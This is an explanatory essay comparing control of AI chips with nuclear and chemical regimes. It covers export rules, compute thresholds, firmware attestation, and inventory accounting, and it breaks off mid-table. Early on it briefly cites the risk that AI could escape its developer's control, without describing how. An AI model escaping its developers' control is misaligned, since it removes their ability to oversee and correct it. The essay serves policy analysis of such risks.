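# Controlling AI chips compared with controlling nuclear and chemical materials

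## The three things being controlled, and what assurance means

Nuclear material, toxic chemicals and AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning that ordinary industry depends on them but they can contribute to harm on a very large scale in the wrong hands. Governments therefore allow trade and use under certain conditions instead of banning them outright, and look for ways to convince one another that the conditions are being met. An assurance regime is the set of rules, declarations, measurements, inspections and responses that let others believe nobody is misusing the controlled goods.

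The nuclear and chemical regimes took decades to build and rest on treaties, while controls on AI chips are a few years old and rest mostly on one country's export law. Some advocates of chip controls still think chips could prove the easiest of these goods to govern, because a chip, unlike a solvent, runs software, and its makers can write restrictions into that software.

### The goods and their makers

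Nuclear material means mainly uranium and plutonium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers want around 90. Only a handful of companies enrich uranium commercially, and most are owned or closely supervised by states. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. A bomb takes only kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so small losses matter.

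The chemical industry is far larger and more scattered. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane and polycarbonate. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning that mustard gas can be made from it. Thousands of mostly private plants handle such chemicals. Non-state groups can also make chemical weapons. In 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself.

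AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Very few firms can make them. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that one company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design the chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers. By comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states.

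A chip injures nobody by itself, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the AI that chips make possible could help terrorists design pathogens or attack power grids, give a state a decisive military lead, or escape its developer's control. The paper proposes controlling chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are intangible and easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller argument: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can withhold a physical good, computing power is easy to measure, and the supply chain is narrow.

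### Two treaties and a licensing system

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the verification system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and check the results against the declaration. In exchange, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

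The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members alike. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, watched members destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The OPCW also inspects civilian industry, more or less intensively depending on which of the treaty's lists, or schedules, a chemical is on. Alongside the treaty, the Australia Group, an informal set of exporting countries, harmonises its members' export controls.

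No treaty controls AI chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has expanded licence requirements for sending advanced chips to China and some other countries, with some reversals. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of tiers, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A rule effective on 15 January 2026 moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm operates.

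Chinese companies could still rent computing power by logging in to a data centre in a third country and using chips that never cross China's border. A new rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out its terms. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to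 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers using data centres abroad to get round the limits on shipments. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Congress may further restrict China's access to chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, contains three measures that would do so. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in November lawmakers were still negotiating whether that bill would include the act, which would require a way to verify whether exported chips had been diverted.

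The United States and China have so far only held talks on AI. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue, to meet again in November, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Both official texts, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this includes the promises to declare chips and admit inspectors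 that a regime modelled on nuclear or chemical controls would need.

Belfield proposes an international agency to certify how countries regulate advanced AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. Judging by nuclear history, such an agreement may not come soon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that major powers will find a similar basis for agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what stability would look like.

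The lack of a treaty also affects who gets assurance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member learns something about every other member. An American export licence may reassure American officials about a buyer in Malaysia, but China learns nothing from it about data centres in Texas.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information, for example by filming a storage pond or photographing a building site from a satellite. Verification means comparing that information with a declaration or a rule and deciding whether the two agree. It requires evidence that the inspected party could not easily have faked. Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations.

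Different bodies often do these jobs. The IAEA monitors and verifies, but it has no power to punish. If its inspectors cannot account for some material, its Board of Governors can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. The OPCW is in much the same position. BIS has more power to enforce its rules but is less able to monitor compliance. It can refuse licences and pursue violators, but a licensed buyer may quietly reroute its chips after they arrive. To catch this, Hendrycks and colleagues want more officers to visit in person and tamper-evident cameras in data centres. Sastry and colleagues add another job, allocation, meaning influence over who gets computing power and for what, which is most of what an export licence does.

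A single chip could combine monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring could consist of the chip sending out a signal from which others can estimate its location. Verification requires that an outside party can confirm the signal came from that particular chip and compare the location with the one on the licence. If the chip then stops working because the two locations differ, it has enforced the rule without an inspector or court. It still makes sense to assess each function separately, because a chip may report its location reliably but have no dependable way of shutting down, and even a shutdown that works perfectly does damage if the location estimate is wrong.

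### Firmware, signatures and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code, stored on the device itself, that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Because the manufacturer can revise firmware without changing any circuits, it can alter the behaviour of chips it has already sold.

A digital signature is a way to prove where a message came from. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the message with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

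To sign anything, a chip must keep its private key where ordinary programs cannot read it. The protected part of the chip that holds the key is the root of trust. When the chip powers on, the root of trust also checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way, and so on for each later layer.

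Attestation puts these pieces together:

1. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's record of genuine chips, and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A valid signature shows which key signed a statement, but the statement may still be false. A thief who extracts the key can sign anything on another machine, and a chip running approved but faulty firmware will pass the test.

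### Uranium or centrifuge?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, with licences, records and inspections. They argue that because chips are "human-designed products, not inert raw substances", states can also have them check their surroundings and lock themselves after tampering. They think firmware updates could achieve this without a physical redesign, because chips such as the H100 already have security features that companies use to protect their data. Aguirre says built-in security makes AI chips "far *more* manageable" than uranium. He cites mobile phones as a precedent, because they accept only approved system software and their owners can disable them if they are stolen.

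The two proposals need different levels of security from the same technology. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from smugglers, terrorists and small hostile states, and they say firmware will not give perfect security or replace export controls. Firmware that made half of all smuggled chips useless would still achieve much of their aim. Aguirre wants hard worldwide caps on computation that also bind the United States and China. In that case, a major government may want to break the lock, with the chip in its own building and years to work on it. The phone is a weaker precedent here, because the owner of a stolen phone wants the lock to hold.

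The word "inert" also leaves out uranium's radioactivity. Sastry and colleagues note that much of nuclear inspection relies on matching the radiation a material emits to its properties. Chips emit no such radiation, which makes them harder to detect at a port. Uranium emits its radiation without any human design. A chip can transmit far more information, but only if people design the message and protect the key that secures it.

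An individual chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, because chips do the processing and data is the material being processed. Sastry and colleagues make this point in a footnote, correcting the usual analogy they begin with. In that analogy, making chips corresponds to mining and milling uranium, and training a model corresponds to enrichment.

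The difference between uranium and centrifuges matters for the design of a control regime. Inspectors can weigh uranium as it enters and leaves a plant to check whether any is missing. A centrifuge stays in place and keeps working, and the same machine can enrich uranium for a reactor or, with more passes, for a bomb. Inspectors can count centrifuges to estimate how fast a state could produce bomb material. Analysts call the minimum time needed to make enough for one weapon the breakout time, and it depends largely on enrichment capacity.

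The same arithmetic works for chips. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ of them per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, would need about 1,600 years. Ten thousand H100s would need about two months. Someone with a perfect count of the chips could calculate that time, but could not tell from the count whether the chips spent it training a model or answering customers' questions.

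The centrifuge comparison also weakens the claim about human design. Centrifuges are designed by humans too, and they run on electronic controllers. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. But nuclear safeguards do not depend on centrifuges that lock themselves, so being manufactured is not enough to set chips apart. If chips are different, the most likely reason is that a few companies can put a secret key and signed firmware into nearly every advanced chip before it is sold.

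Even the better analogy fails for what each process produces. Enriched uranium is a heavy, radioactive material that has to be moved and stored, while a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, because published knowledge of bomb design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, whereas someone with moderate expertise and a capable model's weights can skip the expensive training. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy may run on chips that no regime monitors.

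## Deciding what to control and how much of it matters

Governments setting up a control regime have to decide which goods to cover and how much of each could do serious harm. If they set that threshold too high, violators can do serious harm while staying below it, and if they set it too low, inspectors spend their time checking paint factories and university computers that pose little risk.

### Kilograms of nuclear material

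The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary gives 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for metal lost in processing and machining, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity determines how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect and how often they visit.

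An advisory group of safeguards experts recommended the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A US diplomatic cable of October 1977 proposed the same 8, 25 and 75 kg, adding that 100 kg would do as well as 75. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the cable's figures were not based on a formal study. The commission's staff thought the uranium values were inconsistent. No amount of low-enriched uranium can be made directly into a bomb, so either 75 kg was too strict or 25 kg was too lax. The staff also worried that readers would assume that thefts of smaller amounts were harmless.

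Cochran argues that the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values are about eight times too high. He cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of how much material different builders would need. A highly skilled designer could get a yield of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT, from 1 kg of plutonium. A builder with little skill would need 6 kg for 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The IAEA's 8 kg therefore looks reasonable for a beginner who wants a Nagasaki-sized bomb and wastes some of the metal, but far too high for an expert who would accept a smaller bomb.

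Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy, which assumes a different adversary, uses a value of 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that value. The 1977 values remain partly because changing them is expensive. The IAEA is chronically short of money, and its members would have to agree to pay for the extra inspections.

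Nuclear thresholds can stay fixed because the physics of plutonium fission does not change, and better bomb design can reduce the plutonium needed only to a limited extent. On the estimates Cochran cites, going from low to high skill cuts the plutonium in a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg to 3 kg. The IAEA's figure may be wrong, but the error will be about the same size in ten years.

### Lists of chemicals, and a rule about purpose

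The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules, ranked roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance (2016). Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient and mustard gas precursor, is on Schedule 2. Phosgene, which industry makes in bulk, is on Schedule 3. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could switch to making more dangerous ones.

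For chemicals outside Schedule 1, members declare plants above one yearly threshold, and the OPCW may inspect plants above a second, higher one. According to *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the second threshold is generally ten times the first, though the gap is narrower for bulk chemicals.

| Category | Declaration above, per year | Inspection above, per year |
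|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The schedules determine what members must declare and where inspectors go, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is on no schedule and a waterworks may store it, but anyone who drops a barrel of it on a town has used a chemical weapon.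 The quantity condition gives inspectors something to measure, so an ink maker with a hundred times the thiodiglycol its ink requires would have to explain the excess.

The Novichok nerve agents show why the treaty needs the wider rule. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and published accounts had described them long before the OPCW took them up. The schedules still did not change from April 1997 to June 2020, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). In March 2018 a Novichok poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a second incident that June led to a death. In October Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1, and Russia submitted a rival proposal in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the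 CWC*. Russia dropped its objections after other members accepted most of the additions it had proposed. The members adopted both sets in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), about 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

The drafters had tried to anticipate new variants by listing families of molecules instead of single ones. The descriptions in the Western proposal cover about 3 × 10¹¹ possible structures. Yet in August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was on no schedule, though the general-purpose criterion still covered it. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, but still finds the schedules useful for verification. He also asks how the officials who apply the treaty can know what a chemical is intended for. Even checking whether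 a molecule belongs to a listed family may be straightforward for a chemist but is likely to be impractical for officials without that training.

### Thresholds for chips and for training

Regulators have set thresholds for both chips and the training of models. The American export rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and were therefore legal to sell to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data exchange limit and set the main limit at 4,800 units of total processing performance, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. An H100 scores more than three times the main limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, also exceeded it, and Nvidia made a slower version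 for China.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) judge that the 2023 definition covered the relevant chips, citing buyers' shift from legal workarounds to smuggling. That judgment is a little generous, because Nvidia also designed the H20 to fit under the new limits and sold it in China until the US government required a licence in April 2025. Controls have since loosened in practice, and the H200, which scores about the same as the H100, is now eligible for case-by-case licences.

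Training thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law later that year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European and American rules rely on developers' own figures, and that neither government set up an independent way to check them.

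A plutonium bomb physically requires plutonium, whereas a count of operations is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

### How many chips a large training run takes

To turn a training threshold into a number of chips, divide the total operations by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

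A chip's utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that it sustains in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,000 such chips, and a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200.

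Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, reaches about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the same 16-bit numbers, which reduces the number of chips needed for the 10²⁶ run to about 14,300. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers can double the speed and use about 7,100 chips. The export score adjusts for the bit length of the numbers, but the training thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

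Better algorithms reduce the total computing power a developer needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a developer could then match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using about an eighth of the operations.

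| Case | FLOP needed | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100-class chip today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| B200 today | 10²⁶ | 14,300 |
| B200 after two years of better algorithms | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1,800 |
| B200 after four years of better algorithms | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 220 |

The estimate is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time and past progress may not continue at the same pace. That range puts the two-year figure between about 500 and 4,400 chips. But the fall in the number of chips needed matters for rules already in force. The 12-million-unit limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access equals about 330 B200s. If the central estimate held for four years, a data centre below that limit could in three months train a model as capable as one that takes 14,300 of the same chips today.

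### What wears the thresholds down

Over time, a fixed training threshold covers too many ordinary models and misses too many capable ones. Ansari reports that the computing power behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, or 16-fold in two years, so a threshold that only a few leading models once crossed comes to cover many ordinary ones. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, eventually to below the threshold. Raising the threshold relieves the developers of ordinary models, but it also lets more capable models go unexamined.

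Aarne and Petrie answer the point about efficiency by arguing that the same algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models will keep coming from the largest clusters. The owners of those clusters can use the models to build defences before weaker groups catch up. A regime then only has to govern the frontier as it moves, rather than restrict any particular ability permanently.

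This answer works well for the military balance between states, where what matters is who is ahead. It works less well for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the model only has to be good enough for that task, and a better one elsewhere does not make it safer. The answer then holds only if vaccines, screening and other defences arrive first and reach everyone, which is far from certain. Aarne and Petrie accept that even small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat, and in that case they would rely on police and intelligence agencies instead.

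Distillation is a more direct way around a training threshold. A developer has a large model produce many answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains some of the large model's ability, but its own count of training operations stays low. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained a set of much smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model. Regulators could add the large model's operations to the smaller model's total, but only if they knew which large model the developer had used.

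Training thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. Since 2024 developers have improved results by having models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and by running many attempts at once. Generating a token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters. A thousand H100-class chips at 10 per cent utilisation would produce about 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 copies working in parallel at 50 tokens a second each. A cluster that would need years to train such a model could run a stolen one at that scale within days. Controls on chips work better here than controls on training, because running that many copies still requires the thousand chips.

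Developers can also spread training over distant sites. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with fast links. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. But Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, across several of its data centres.

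Splitting a run across sites weakens rules that apply to each building separately, though the run still needs the same number of chips. Forty-three data centres with 750 H100s each would all sit below the 12-million-unit line, but together they could complete the 10²⁶ run in about 90 days if the slow links between them didn't delay it. A regulator would have to count sites that serve the same customer together. Ansari notes that methods for recognising AI training from power use and network traffic become less accurate when a run is split between providers.

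Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on home computers, and would probably exempt gaming cards. They admit that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips, but say a buyer collecting enough of them would stand out. That seems right for frontier training, but watching for large purchases helps less against a small group that already has a model and only wants to run it.

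### Revising the numbers

Thresholds can change, however. The AI Act lets the European Commission adjust its figure, though Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment. The American chip rules have changed several times since 2022, much faster than the chemical schedules, mainly because one government can rewrite its own rules without asking 190 others. Rules set by an international agreement on chips would be slower to change.

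Unlike plutonium already in storage, AI chips could carry rules that can be changed after the chips are made. Aarne and Petrie propose sealing a second processor, called a guarantee processor, in with each AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. If the parties decided that 10²⁶ FLOP was too high a limit for an unapproved run, they could sign an update that would lower the limit on every chip that installed it.

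The update only reaches chips that have the device. A separate threshold determines which chips must have it, and Aarne and Petrie say software cannot settle that threshold, because a country that makes its own chips could build them without the device. Governments would have to negotiate the threshold repeatedly, much as they did over Novichok. Each time they lowered it, chips already sold without the device under the old threshold would remain in use with no built-in rules.

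Aarne and Petrie's partial remedy resembles the two-step chemical thresholds. They would require owners to register data-centre chips starting at a fairly low level of performance, because keeping a register is cheap, and impose heavier duties only for more powerful chips. If weaker chips later proved dangerous, officials would at least know who had them.

### A general-purpose criterion for chips

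Governments could also try to copy the chemical treaty's wider rule. A version for chips might control any computing hardware that its holder intends for a prohibited purpose, and require the type and number of chips to fit the declared purpose. Such a rule would cover the 43 small data centres and a hall full of gaming cards. American export law already goes a little way in this direction, since the November 2026 rule depends on what the exporter knows about the chips' destination. Aarne and Petrie also allow for defining controlled chips by their intended use or user.

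Governments have not agreed on which uses of AI chips to prohibit. They agree that poisoning people is wrong and can usually recognise it when it happens, but training a large model harms nobody in itself, and the same model may be used to repair software or attack it. The parties would have to prohibit specific acts, such as training a model to design biological weapons, or training above an agreed size without notice, which would again require a numerical threshold.

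Inspectors would also learn less from quantities of chips than from quantities of chemicals. An order for too much thiodiglycol is suspicious because the amount needed to make ink is roughly known. A company may use thirty thousand chips to serve a chatbot's customers or to train its successor, and it will probably want to do both. Checking quantities would still catch crude cases, such as a trading firm with no customers that buys 5,000 chips.

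No one could program the criterion into a chip either. Firmware can count operations and compare the total with a signed limit, but it cannot detect the owner's intentions, so it is even less able to apply the criterion than a customs officer who cannot identify a nerve agent. The criterion would have to be a legal rule that people apply after the fact, while the chips enforce the numerical limits. Someone who linked thousands of unregulated gaming cards to train a forbidden model would then be breaking the law even though no chip had blocked the training.

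## Counting declared stock and finding what was hidden

Once the parties have agreed what to control, each owner declares what it holds. Inspectors then check whether everything on the list is still there and whether the owner has anything that is not on it. Plutonium is hard to count exactly but leaves traces wherever people handle it. AI chips are easy to count but leave no traces, so inspectors would probably be good at noticing when declared chips are missing and much worse at finding a small secret stock.

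### Plutonium in the pipes

Nuclear inspectors audit a plant much as an accountant audits a warehouse. At the end of a set period, usually a year, they compare what the plant should hold with what it measures:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If it measures 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen the plutonium, but it may also be coating the inside of a pipe or sitting in badly measured waste drums, or one of the instruments may be slightly off. The difference between the expected and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero, even at a plant where nobody has taken any plutonium.

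The error matters most where large amounts of plutonium are in solution. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel and dissolves it in acid. The operator estimates the plutonium in a tank by multiplying the volume of liquid by the concentration in a small sample, and both measurements have errors. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes a standard error of about 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through the plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, so 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

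Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. If they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they must ignore any gap smaller than about 130 kg (1.65 times the standard error). A thief would have to take about 260 kg, more than thirty significant quantities, before the measured gap had a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold.

Balancing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. A month's throughput is about 670 kg, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that is 6.7 kg, so inspectors could reliably notice a loss of about 22 kg. A patient thief who took 2 kg a month would stay well within the measurement error and have 24 kg after a year. Adding up the monthly results catches some of this, because random errors partly cancel. But a tank with a faulty calibration gives an error in the same direction every month, which does not average out however many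 months are added.

Measured stock sometimes falls far short of the records. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plutonium measured at its Tokai pilot plant over 25 years was 206 kg less than the calculated amount. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the incoming fuel. At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked for months before staff found the leak in April 2005. By then, liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The plant's material accounts helped reveal the leak, but much too late to have stopped a theft.

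Inspectors therefore use other tools to detect what the balance misses. Once they have measured and sealed a container, they do not have to measure it again as long as the seal is intact and nobody can open and restore it unnoticed. Cameras film storage ponds and the routes by which material could leave. Instruments in the tanks record level, density and temperature, so that inspectors can spot a transfer the operator did not report. Inspectors also check the pipework while the plant is being built, because a hidden pipe could carry material past all these checks. These measures do not reduce the 80 kg, but they leave fewer ways to remove plutonium under cover of the measurement error.

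Inspectors don't need such a balance for some nuclear material, such as fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. These are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors count them and check that they are genuine. AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than like plutonium in a tank.

### Chemical declarations

The chemical treaty requires less exact accounting than the rules for nuclear material do. Each member collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for the coming year are due at least 60 days before it starts, or 90 days for Schedule 1 chemicals.

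Inspectors then visit a selection of plants. Between 1997 and the end of August 2025, they carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, as well as 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2027 figure is the annual target that members set in 2014, and the OPCW fell below it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

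Only six of the 2025 missions included sampling and analysis. On most visits, inspectors compare production records with the declaration, look at the equipment and ask whether the plant could be making a Schedule 1 chemical. This is probably sensible, because material accounting could not detect the loss of enough material for an attack. A plant making 10,000 tonnes of phosgene a year, with flow meters accurate to 1 per cent, has an uncertainty of 100 tonnes, whereas Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with a few litres of sarin. Inspectors have a better chance of noticing unusual equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and heavy ventilation at a plant whose products do not require them.

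The declarations also depend on national laws, because a government without comprehensive legislation to carry out the treaty may have no power to make a company report. By November 2025, 131 of the 193 members had such legislation, and the other 62 had partial laws or none. The OPCW also ran short of money in 2025, when members paid their contributions so late that by October it had spent its entire reserve, which covers about five weeks of work.

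### A register of chips

AI chips leave the factory as separate units, each with its own serial number and, in recent models, a secret key that identifies it. A registry would first record every chip at the factory. The seller and buyer would both confirm each sale, and owners would report moves, breakdowns and scrapping. The equation for plutonium still applies, but without the measurement error. If a company has bought 100,000 chips, sold 10,000 and scrapped 500, an inspector should find exactly 89,500.

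Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. They want it to include powerful chips without built-in rules, because anyone with a large stock of those could avoid the rules on the others. For American export controls, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner reported only its own chips, every sale would pass responsibility to a new company, which might be dishonest.

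Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and they check *n* at random, then

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of 100,000 declared chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed rises quickly if inspectors want to detect smaller losses.

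| Chips missing from 100,000 | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
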